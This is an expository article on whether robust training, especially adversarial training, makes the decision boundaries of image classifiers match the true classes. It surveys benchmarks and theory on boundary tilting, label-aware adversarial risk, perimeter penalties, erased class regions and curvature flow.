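# Decision boundaries of neural networks, and whether robust training makes them match the true classes

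## Decision boundaries, true classes and robust training

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It returns a label for every possible input, including random static, so it divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is where those regions meet. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way put most photographs in the right region, but their boundaries run so close to the photographs that a change too small for a person to notice can move a photograph into the wrong region. Robust training is a family of methods that push the boundary away from the data. The most studied is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it misclassify them.

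A network could keep every training photograph far from its decision boundary and still divide cats from dogs where no person would. Whether robust training makes boundaries match the true classes is therefore a separate question from whether it stops attacks, and the answer depends on what counts as a true class. Nearly all the evidence comes from images, mainly from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes.

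### Scores, regions and distances

For an input $x$, a network with $C$ classes computes $C$ numbers, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, known as scores or logits. A softmax function usually turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. This keeps their order, so the predicted label is the class with the highest score either way. The decision region of class $i$ is the set of all inputs where $f_i$ is the largest score, and the decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs where

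$$f_i(x) = f_j(x) \quad \text{and no other score is higher.}$$

The second condition matters because two scores can tie at an input that the network gives a third label, and no boundary runs there.

The boundary distance of $x$, also called its margin, is the length of the smallest change that alters the label:

$$d_p(x) = \min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{such that } x + r \text{ gets a different label from } x.$$

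The subscript $p$ stands for the norm, the rule for measuring length. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, which in an image means one colour value of one pixel. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets every colour value shift by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Neither norm tracks human vision very well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a change of $\epsilon$ to one corner pixel and a change of $\epsilon$ to the whole image have the same $\ell_\infty$ size, although people see them quite differently. Distances in the two norms are also not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74,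 while the usual $\ell_2$ budget on the same dataset is 0.5.

If the scores are linear, the difference between the top two can be written as $w \cdot x + b$. The $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is then $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the $\ell_2$ length of $w$, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the same numerator divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for the nearest point on the boundary. If they miss it, the distance they find is too large.

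The distance from an input to the decision boundary depends strongly on direction. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that a typical network's boundary is far away in most random directions, so random noise has to be very strong before it changes the label. Yet for virtually any input, the boundary is very close in some direction. A linear classifier shows how both can be true. In a space of $D$ dimensions, a random step of length one has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ along the shortest path to the boundary. The boundary is therefore roughly $\sqrt{D}$ times as far away in a random direction as in the closest one, or about 55 times as far for CIFAR-10.

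### How adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget so that the classifier errs although the true class has not changed. Adversarial training fits the network to such inputs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

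Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimum asks for weights that do well even against it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the procedure approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

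1. Take a training image and add a small random perturbation $\delta$ from within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every colour value a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, whatever the size of its gradient.
4. Project back into the budget: wherever the total change to a colour value exceeds $\epsilon$, cut it back to $\epsilon$.
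5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, hold $\delta$ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$ with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 20/255, so the search can cross the allowed box and still change direction. They estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They use a variant of the loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under perturbation.

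An altered image that gets the wrong label has crossed the decision boundary, and the weight update tends to push the boundary back past it. Repeating this over the whole training set moves the boundary out of a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around each image, at least as far as the search can detect. The procedure uses no labels for anything beyond those boxes, and it assumes without checking that each altered image still belongs to its original class.

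### Other ways to move the boundary

Randomized smoothing changes how predictions are made without changing the network. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the network assigns that label to a noisy copy with probability $p$ above one half, then no $\ell_2$ change to the input shorter than $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the result, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This bound is proven, whereas a failed PGD attack means only that the search found no adversarial example. The bound applies to the decision boundary of the smoothed classifier, not that of the original network.

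Gradient penalties start from the linear formula for distance. If the score difference changes slowly with the pixels, the boundary ought to be far away. That inference holds only while the function stays close to linear, which is why curvature penalties go further and punish changes in the gradient between an image and a point nearby. Local linearisation punishes the gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation across the budget. A leaderboard from late 2020 at RobustBench, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, shows how unequal these methods were on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

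| Training | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Regularised input gradient (Jacobian) | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Curvature penalty | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Local linearisation | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% |

The networks differ in size, so the differences between the last three rows cannot be attributed to the method alone. This caveat does not apply to the first two rows, where acting on the gradient at the image itself, at least in that form, left the boundary well inside the budget for almost every image.

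### How robust the best networks are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Apart from ties, an image counts if the network labels it correctly and its distance to the decision boundary exceeds $\epsilon$, so robust accuracy gives one point on the distribution of boundary distances. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes both white-box methods, which use the network's gradients, and black-box methods, which use only its outputs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a large-scale study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. A stronger attack can still lower any robust accuracy measured this way.

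*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the highest robust accuracies on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The same two networks correctly classify 93.6% and 78.80% of unaltered images. The newest model in that list dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took the leading adversarially trained networks, at 73.71% and 59.56%, and inserted an operator before each activation function without further training. When an internal feature is close to its average over the training set, the operator replaces it with that average, so small perturbations have less effect. The operator also passes no gradient for the values it blocks. This hinders white-box attacks in particular, so the two records depend more than usual on the black-box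 part of AutoAttack.

Bunzel compared each robust model with a conventionally trained one of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate on ordinary images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but about half of those across the whole benchmark are only to a related architecture. The lower accuracy complicates the question of whether robust training makes boundaries match the true classes, because the robust boundary lies further from most photographs but also puts more of them on the wrong side.

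### Four standards for a match

Whether a decision boundary matches the true classes depends on where one takes the true class regions to be. Researchers use at least four standards to decide this, and a boundary can meet one while failing another.

Statistical theory uses the Bayes classifier as its standard. This rule gives every input its most probable label under the true distribution, and no rule makes fewer errors. It does not determine the correct label where data never occur, which is nearly all of pixel space, because every label does equally well there. A classifier that minimises robust error can differ from the Bayes classifier even with unlimited data, because requiring robustness to small perturbations acts roughly like a penalty on the length of the boundary.

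In a synthetic dataset, the researcher writes the rule that generates the inputs and can judge a decision boundary against it. Tanay and Griffin built such a dataset from images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it learned weights near zero on the left and even weights on the right. Moving an image with a black right half to the boundary turns that half grey, and moving it the same distance again turns it white, which makes the image a member of the other class. The generating rule, the Bayes classifier and a human viewer all give the same classes here, and ordinary training found the boundary between them without adversarial training.

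That agreement can fail even in a simple case. Suppose two classes produce numbers equally often from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. The Bayes boundary is at zero, but about 16% of each class's numbers fall on the other side of it. The Bayes classifier assigns these numbers to a class that didn't produce them, and no other boundary would have a lower overall error rate.

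Most people who call an adversarial example a mistake are judging it by human categorisation, which can contradict the benchmark's labels. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to defeat their best network. They estimated human accuracy at around 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fitted its original label. The benchmark would mark a network wrong for agreeing with people on the images that no longer fitted. Robustness also does not guarantee agreement with people, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which studied ImageNet networks trained at 4/255.

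The last standard is whether similar classes have neighbouring regions, for example whether the region for cats borders the region for dogs more than it borders the region for trucks. This requires first deciding which classes are similar, and the answer depends on the measure of similarity. Dolphins are closer to cows than to sharks in a zoological taxonomy, but closer to sharks in outline. Correct neighbours also don't guarantee correctly placed boundaries. A network could place the cat region next to the dog region and still draw the boundary between them through the middle of the true cats. It could also label every real photograph correctly and still have the cat region border the truck region among images of static.

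### A tilted boundary in two dimensions

The boundary-tilting account of Tanay and Griffin explains how a classifier can be perfectly accurate and yet lie very close to its data, and a plane is enough to show it. Let every input of one class sit at $x_1 = +1$ and every input of the other at $x_1 = -1$, all on the line $x_2 = 0$. Draw a straight boundary through the origin, and let its normal, the unit vector at right angles to it, make an angle $\theta$ with the $x_1$ axis. The score is

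$$f(x) = x_1 \cos\theta + x_2 \sin\theta,$$

which equals $+\cos\theta$ for the first class and $-\cos\theta$ for the second. The signs are right for every tilt short of 90 degrees. Every straight boundary through the origin is therefore perfectly accurate except the horizontal one, which runs along the data.

A boundary tilted by $\theta$ from upright lies at distance $\cos\theta$ from each class. The distance is 1 with no tilt, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0.1 at about 84 degrees. At 84 degrees, the shortest path from the point (1, 0) to the boundary ends at roughly (0.99, −0.10), so almost all of the movement is off the line that contains the data. The boundary crosses that line at the origin, one unit away, whatever the tilt, so no test input drawn from the same source could reveal the difference.

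Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon = 0.5$ rules out tilts above 60 degrees, because they put the boundary within 0.5 of the data and so lower robust accuracy. Every tilt below 60 degrees has perfect robust accuracy, so robust accuracy can't be used to choose among them. Changing only the norm, to $\ell_\infty$ with the same $\epsilon$, moves the cut-off to 45 degrees, because the distance to the boundary becomes $\cos\theta / (\cos\theta + |\sin\theta|)$.

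If the true boundary is upright, adversarial training has narrowed the range of boundaries around it. But if the true boundary were tilted by 70 degrees, the data would look exactly the same. It would then lie 0.34 from each class, and training with a budget of 0.5 would rule it out. The robust boundary is a better guess at the true one only under the assumption that true classes do not change within the budget. That assumption has to come from somewhere other than the data on the line.

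For a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, adversarial training straightens the boundary more than robust accuracy requires. Under standard training, every gradient step has a zero $x_2$ component because the data do, so the weight on $x_2$ keeps its initial value and the tilt shrinks only as the other weight grows. Adversarial training shifts each input in $x_2$ against that weight, and the update then shrinks the weight directly. The tilt falls towards zero, well below the 60 degrees that the budget allows. This extra straightening comes from the loss and from the restriction to straight lines. A deep network can bend its boundary wherever it is more than 0.5 from the data, because the objective does not constrain it there.

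Smoothing alone does not remove the tilt here, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and a majority vote over noisy inputs gives the same straight boundary. Adding noise during training would help, because it spreads the data in $x_2$ and makes a steeply tilted boundary cause errors.

Tanay and Griffin prove the general version for linear classifiers. They measure a boundary by its deviation angle, the angle between its normal and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. In the plane above, this angle is $\theta$. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no classifications, and tilting it along a direction of low variance changes very few. In one of their examples, the variance along the tilt is a millionth of the variance across it, and rotating the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2%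 of the inputs. The boundary with the fewest errors often deviates somewhat from the nearest-centroid one, and that much tilt improves accuracy. Tilt beyond that point does harm without improving accuracy, and they attribute it to overfitting under weak regularisation.

For deep networks, the account is a plausible extrapolation. An image dataset probably varies along far fewer directions than it has pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) center their geometric framework on this gap. They argue that if the data occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, an attacker has many ways to step off that surface, and a boundary that classifies the manifold well can still misclassify points right beside it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along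 directions of low variance, so that adversarial examples for a robust network stay close to the data manifold. One can derive this for a straight boundary in the plane. For a deep network, the conjecture concerns directions in which the training set holds almost no information, and testing it requires either a dataset whose true boundary is known or a measurement of where the trained boundary runs.

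## What theory says about the optimal robust boundary

The example in the plane allowed only straight boundaries, but mathematical work on adversarial training usually lets the classifier divide input space in any way. It also assumes unlimited data and a search that always finds the worst perturbation. Under these assumptions, training produces the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, which is the probability that an input from the true distribution gets the wrong label under the worst perturbation within the budget. If this classifier's boundary still differs from the true one, the cause must be the objective. Most of the results concern two classes, called class 0 and class 1 below.

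### Perturbations that change the true class

The usual objective counts an error whenever a perturbation within the budget makes the classifier's label differ from the original one, even if the perturbed input really does belong to the other class. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a definition that leaves such perturbations out. It relies on a base classifier $g$, for instance a human viewer, whose label counts as the true one everywhere. A perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ is adversarial for a classifier $f$ only if

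$$f(x) = g(x), \quad g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne g(x).$$

The label-aware adversarial risk, $R_{\text{aware}}(f)$, is the probability that an input has such a perturbation. Training minimises $R(f) + \lambda R_{\text{aware}}(f)$, where $R$ is the ordinary error rate and $\lambda$ is a weight.

If $g$ is a Bayes classifier and $f$ can be any measurable function, every minimiser of this sum is also a Bayes classifier. By assumption, $g$ has the lowest possible ordinary error. Its label-aware risk is zero, because no perturbation can change $g$'s label and also leave it the same. So $g$ minimises both terms, and any other minimiser of the sum must match it on both terms. That minimiser therefore also has the lowest possible ordinary error, which makes it a Bayes classifier. With the logistic loss instead of an error count, the theorem also requires the probability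 of the more probable class to exceed one half by some fixed amount at almost every input. If $g$ is not a Bayes classifier, the two terms conflict, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the optimum closer to $g$.

On this definition accuracy and robustness are compatible, and adversarial training can look unnecessary. Suggala and colleagues conclude that ordinary training would be enough if there were only one Bayes rule and training could find it exactly. (Strictly, the rule has to be unique at every input that a perturbation can reach. Relabelling a set of probability zero leaves ordinary error unchanged, but a perturbation can still land on that set.)

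Image data probably allow many Bayes-optimal classifiers, because the labels a classifier assigns in a gap between classes or off the data manifold do not affect its ordinary error. These classifiers can differ greatly in adversarial risk, because perturbations move inputs into those empty regions.

Suggala and colleagues consider two normal distributions that vary in only $k$ of $d$ dimensions. They prove that gradient descent on the ordinary loss, started from small random weights, converges to a Bayes classifier whose label-aware risk is at least 95%. The $\ell_\infty$ budget needed for this shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d-k}$, so more empty dimensions make the classifier easier to fool. As in the plane, each weight on an empty dimension keeps its initial value, and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can shift the input along all of these dimensions at once.

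Adding the label-aware risk removes this freedom at essentially every point that a class-preserving perturbation can reach, because the remaining minimisers agree with $g$ there. But an algorithm that minimises this risk would need the true labels of perturbed images, which come from $g$. Suggala and colleagues suggest querying the base classifier or using a pretrained teacher network in its place, and they leave the design of such an algorithm to future work.

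Even when the Bayes rule is unique, a classifier that only comes close to it can be far from robust. In another of their examples, the data vary in every dimension, but only a few dimensions carry information about the class. A linear classifier with tiny weights on the uninformative dimensions can have an error rate within 2 percentage points of the Bayes error and still have a label-aware risk of at least 95%.

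### The margin condition

Ordinary adversarial training does not use $g$ and assumes that every perturbed input keeps its label. Suggala and colleagues show that minimising ordinary error plus $\lambda$ times the usual adversarial term still yields a Bayes classifier under a margin condition, which requires some Bayes rule to give, with probability one, the same label to an input and to everything within $\epsilon$ of it. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary adversarial training. If no Bayes rule meets the condition, the minimisers are no longer Bayes classifiers once $\lambda$ is large enough.

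They checked this with two squares of side 2, one for each class, with a gap of 2 between them. Each training label was wrong with probability 0.3, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30%. They drew 100,000 samples and adversarially trained linear classifiers with various $\ell_\infty$ budgets $\epsilon$. The error rate stayed at 30% for budgets up to $\epsilon = 1$, which is half the gap. With larger budgets it could rise, though for small $\lambda$ it did not.

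A calculation for $\lambda = 1$ shows why the optimal boundary need not move as soon as the margin condition fails. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1, perturbations start to reach correctly labelled inputs at the inner edges of the squares, so an upright boundary in the middle of the gap has an adversarial risk of $0.3 + 0.35(\epsilon - 1)$. Giving every input the same label has a risk of 0.5 for every $\epsilon$. The middle boundary is therefore better until $\epsilon$ reaches about 1.57, after which the best classifier gives every input the same label. The difficulty here comes from the amount of data near the boundary, not from noisy labels.

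### Adversarial risk as error plus perimeter

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2023), in *The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification*, expressed that observation as an exact identity. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to class 1, and $A^c$ the rest. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the proportions of classes 0 and 1 in the data, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ the distributions of their inputs.

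An input that already has the wrong label counts as an error with or without a perturbation. The only additional errors come from correctly labelled inputs that a perturbation can carry across the boundary. These are class 0 inputs outside $A$ but within $\epsilon$ of it, and class 1 inputs inside $A$ but within $\epsilon$ of its complement. Adding them to the ordinary error $R(A)$ gives

$$R_\epsilon(A) = R(A) + w_0\,\rho_0\{x \in A^c : \mathrm{dist}(x, A) < \epsilon\} + w_1\,\rho_1\{x \in A : \mathrm{dist}(x, A^c) < \epsilon\}.$$

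Bungert and colleagues write the last two terms as $\epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A)$ and call $\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter. In two dimensions, a strip reaching $\epsilon$ to either side of a smooth boundary of length $L$ has an area of about $2\epsilon L$, so dividing the amount of data in the strip by $\epsilon$ gives a quantity proportional to length, which explains the name "perimeter". $\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon$ is nonlocal because it depends on data up to $\epsilon$ away from the boundary.

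This perimeter differs from ordinary length in two ways. It counts only data, so a boundary through empty space adds nothing to it, however long and crooked the boundary is. It also counts only inputs the classifier labels correctly, so a classifier can sometimes lower its perimeter by misclassifying inputs that it used to get right. The identity holds for every $\epsilon$ and for any way of measuring distance. Switching from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ changes the shape of the strip, and therefore the boundary that minimises the total.

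Adversarial training is thus ordinary training with a penalty for every correctly labelled input near the boundary. Bungert and colleagues prove that, for Euclidean distance and any positive $\epsilon$, this penalty gives at least one optimal region a boundary without corners, even when the Bayes boundary is jagged. That smooth boundary cannot exactly match a true boundary that has corners.

### A true region that disappears

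The penalty can remove a true region entirely, as a one-dimensional example shows. Inputs lie along a line with uniform density $p$. Class 1 occupies an interval of width $w$, class 0 occupies the rest, and the labels have no noise. The Bayes classifier assigns class 1 to exactly that interval and makes no errors.

Keeping the interval has a price at each of its two ends. Inputs within $\epsilon$ of an end, on either side, can cross it, so each end costs $2\epsilon p$ and both together cost $4\epsilon p$. (If the interval is narrower than $2\epsilon$ the strips inside it overlap, and the total is $(w + 2\epsilon)p$.) Labelling the whole line as class 0 gets every class 1 input wrong, which costs $wp$, but it leaves no boundary to cross. Erasing the interval is therefore cheaper whenever

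$$w < 4\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cut-off width is 0.4. Keeping an interval of width 0.3 adds $0.4p$ to the adversarial risk and erasing it adds $0.3p$, so the optimal classifier erases it. Keeping an interval of width 0.5 also adds $0.4p$, but erasing it adds $0.5p$, so the optimal classifier keeps it. A network that minimizes adversarial risk therefore has no region for the class in the narrower interval, even though the class exists there.

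The label-aware risk leads to the opposite result. With the true labels as $g$, keeping the interval adds no risk, whatever its width, because a perturbation that carries an input across the true boundary also changes its true class. The interval disappears under the usual objective only because that objective counts all such crossings as attacks.

In two dimensions curvature matters as well. Replace the interval with a disc of radius $r$, again with uniform density and noiseless labels, and consider only classifiers whose class 1 region is a disc with the same centre. If its radius $s$ is within $\epsilon$ of $r$, and $s$ is at least $\epsilon$, the adversarial risk is

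$$p\pi\big[(s+\epsilon)^2 - (s-\epsilon)^2\big] = 4\pi p\, s\, \epsilon,$$

which falls as $s$ shrinks. Shrinking further than $r - \epsilon$ only adds errors, so the best radius is $r - \epsilon$ as long as $r$ exceeds $2\epsilon$. Smaller discs vanish, at the same cut-off of $4\epsilon$ in width as the interval. With $r = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the robust boundary sits at 0.4 and gives 36% of the true disc to the wrong class.

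The same reasoning in $D$ dimensions leaves a fraction $(1 - \epsilon/r)^D$ of the ball. When $\epsilon$ is a tenth of the radius and $D = 100$, less than 0.003% remains, so keeping the ball gives barely less robust error than erasing it. Images do not fill balls uniformly, so these figures are a poor guide to CIFAR-10, but the one-dimensional case can badly understate the loss when data surround a boundary on all sides.

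None of this happens if a gap of at least $2\epsilon$ separates every class 1 input from every class 0 input. A boundary through the middle of the gap has no data within $\epsilon$, so its perimeter and adversarial risk are both zero, and a classifier can match the true labels and be perfectly robust. The width of a class region no longer matters either. For example, at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the optimal robust classifier still labels an interval of width 0.01 correctly if 0.2 of empty line lies on each side of it.

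If the gap between the classes is wider than $2\epsilon$, the optimal boundary is not unique, because every boundary that stays at least $\epsilon$ from both classes has zero adversarial risk. If the gap is too narrow, even the best classifier can have a high adversarial risk. Bungert and colleagues give an example with data at only two points, −1 for class 0 and +1 for class 1, which are equally likely. When $\epsilon$ is between 1 and 2, some points are within $\epsilon$ of both. Whichever label such a point gets, an adversary can move data from the other class onto it and cause an error, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least one half. Whether the gaps between image classes are wide enough has to be measured.

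### How far the optimal boundary moves

A classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk is called an adversarial Bayes classifier. There may be several, in which case adversarial training has no single optimal boundary. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, worked out when the differences between them matter. Take the regions that two such classifiers assign to the same class. The classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains the overlap of these two and lies within their union is also optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all of them are equivalent.

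In one dimension, for data with a density, Frank proves that each adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one in which every interval, of either class, is longer than $2\epsilon$. The boundary points of this tidy version satisfy a balance condition wherever the densities are continuous. If class 1 lies to the right of a boundary at $a$, then

$$p_1(a + \epsilon) = p_0(a - \epsilon),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the class densities multiplied by the class proportions. Moving the boundary slightly to the right exposes class 1 inputs at $a + \epsilon$ and protects class 0 inputs at $a - \epsilon$, and at the optimum these effects cancel. The Bayes boundary instead needs the densities to be equal at $a$ itself. García Trillos and Murray had derived the same condition for small budgets, and Frank extended it to all of them.

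For the two equally common normal distributions centred on −1 and +1, both conditions hold at zero. The robust boundary stays at zero for every budget up to 1, so adversarial training would not reduce accuracy. Beyond 1, Frank shows that labelling everything as class 0 or everything as class 1 is optimal, and the two are not equivalent.

The result changes if one class sits inside the other. Suppose the classes are equally common and both distributions have mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for class 1 and 2 for class 0. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −1.36 and 1.36 to class 1. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, Frank's formula puts the ends of the robust interval at about −2.35 and 2.35. The ends move outwards because fewer correctly labelled inputs lie near a boundary further out in the tails, and each moves by nearly twice the budget. Ordinary error rises from about 34% to 39%.

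In Frank's other examples, the robust boundary lies within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes boundary. She proves that this always happens if the labels contain no noise and the data fill an interval with a continuous, positive density. It also happens for uniformly distributed data on an interval under mild conditions on the class probabilities. If the robust and Bayes classifiers have the same number $M$ of class 1 intervals, and matching endpoints are at most $\epsilon$ apart, the robust classifier's ordinary error is at most $4\epsilon M K$ higher, where $K$ is an upper bound on the densities.

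These guarantees apply only to boundary points that survive. The erased interval of width 0.3 has no robust boundary points, so the guarantee that each one lies within $\epsilon$ of a true boundary point holds trivially. The bound on ordinary error does not apply there because the number of intervals has changed. Frank also proves that if the data fill an interval and no input's label is certain, raising the budget never increases the number of separate intervals of either class, though it can merge or remove them.

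Classifiers with the same adversarial risk can have different ordinary error. In one example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and class 1 has probability 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. For any $\epsilon$ up to 1/3, every boundary between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ minimizes adversarial risk. At $\epsilon = 1/3$, the ordinary error of these boundaries ranges from 25% for the boundary at zero to about 33% for the boundaries at $\pm 1/3$.

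Another of Frank's examples shows how a class region can be erased. Class 0 occupies the middle of the interval from −1 to 1, with a width of 1/2 and a density of 1/5, and class 1 occupies the rest with a density of 3/5. Because class 1 is denser, the robust boundary moves into class 0 by the full budget on each side. At $\epsilon = 1/8$, the class 0 region can be removed without increasing adversarial risk, which agrees with the $4\epsilon$ rule. Adversarial risk is 10% whether the classifier labels everything as class 1, keeps a class 0 region of half the true width, or keeps any part of that region. Ordinary error is 10% if everything is labeled class 1 and 5% if the half-width region stays. A designer who cares about the true classes would keep the region, but keeping it does not improve the robust objective.

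Uniqueness also affects training, because networks minimise a smooth loss rather than the adversarial error rate. Frank reports follow-up work showing that, for data with a density, driving a convex adversarial loss to its minimum is guaranteed to drive adversarial risk to its minimum if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Most of her results are for one dimension, and she describes uniqueness in higher dimensions as an open question.

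### Small budgets and curvature

As the budget shrinks to zero, the robust boundary should approach a Bayes boundary. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, Bungert and Stinson (2024) asked which one it approaches when there are several. They prove that, under a regularity condition that sufficiently smooth boundaries satisfy, any sequence of solutions has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter. For continuous densities, the weight is the total density of data, so among Bayes boundaries a tiny budget favours short ones that pass through regions with little data.

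The boundary chosen by this preference need not match the true classes. In one of their examples, inputs lie between −2 and 2, and both classes are equally likely at every point from −1 to 1, so a Bayes boundary can lie anywhere in that range. The data are slightly sparser just to the left of −1 than within the range. This difference alone makes −1 the boundary of smallest perimeter, which assigns the whole range to class 1.

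García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, calculated how the boundary starts to move away from the Bayes boundary as $\epsilon$ grows from zero. The formula comes from balancing two costs. Let $\nu$ be the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing into class 1, and let $\rho$ be the total density. Moving the boundary a short distance $t$ along $\nu$ raises ordinary error at a rate $ts$, where $s$ measures how sharply class 1 overtakes class 0 along $\nu$. The perimeter term changes at a rate $\epsilon(\partial_\nu \rho + \rho\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the sum of the principal curvatures, negative where the class 1 region bulges outwards like a disc. Setting the total to zero gives

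$$\frac{t}{\epsilon} = -\frac{\partial_\nu \rho + \rho\,\kappa}{s}.$$

The curvature term pulls bulges in and fills hollows, which straightens the boundary. The density term moves the boundary towards sparser data. Both effects are weak where $s$ is large, because moving a sharp boundary between classes causes many errors. The formula does not apply to the disc example, because the labels there switch abruptly. García Trillos and Murray prove that their equations give the true optimum for small budgets in one dimension. In higher dimensions, their proof assumes the equations have smooth solutions.

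A boundary moves by mean curvature flow when each point on it moves at a speed equal to the curvature there. A straight line stays where it is. A circle of radius $r_0$ in the plane shrinks according to $r^2 = r_0^2 - 2t$, so a circle of radius 0.5 vanishes at time 0.125. The flow shortens boundaries as quickly as possible and removes small round regions before large ones.

Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, prove a link to this flow that extends beyond the first instant. Their procedure modifies adversarial training and runs it repeatedly:

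1. Start with the Bayes region $A_0$.
2. Treat the labels given by the current region $A_k$ as correct.
3. Choose the next region to minimise its nonlocal perimeter plus a charge for every input whose label changes. The charge is the input's distance from the current boundary, divided by $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat, and count each round as $\epsilon$ units of time.

In symbols, the third step is

$$A_{k+1} \in \arg\min_A \int \big|1_A - 1_{A_k}\big|\, \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \partial A_k)}{\epsilon}\, d\rho(x) + \mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A),$$

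where $1_A$ equals 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the sequence of regions converges to a mean curvature flow with an extra drift towards sparse data. The theorem requires smooth densities, a total density bounded away from zero on a bounded convex domain, and a smooth Bayes boundary inside that domain. It covers the flow only until something singular happens, such as a region vanishing or splitting in two.

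The proof depends on the distance penalty, which ordinary adversarial training lacks. Without it, a smooth starting region would never move once $\epsilon$ was small enough. Ordinary adversarial training also keeps the original labels, whereas this procedure replaces them with its own earlier output. The theorem therefore supports the idea that robust training shortens and flattens boundaries, but it does not prove that a network trained with PGD follows mean curvature flow, so flattening in trained networks has to be measured.

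### From arbitrary regions to neural networks

The proofs differ from practice in ways that could change the answer. Most of them cover only two classes, while the image benchmarks have many more. Some of the results on existence and reformulation have multi-class versions, but the curvature results above are binary. The curvature results also assume Euclidean distance and a budget that shrinks to zero, while the main benchmarks use a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget.

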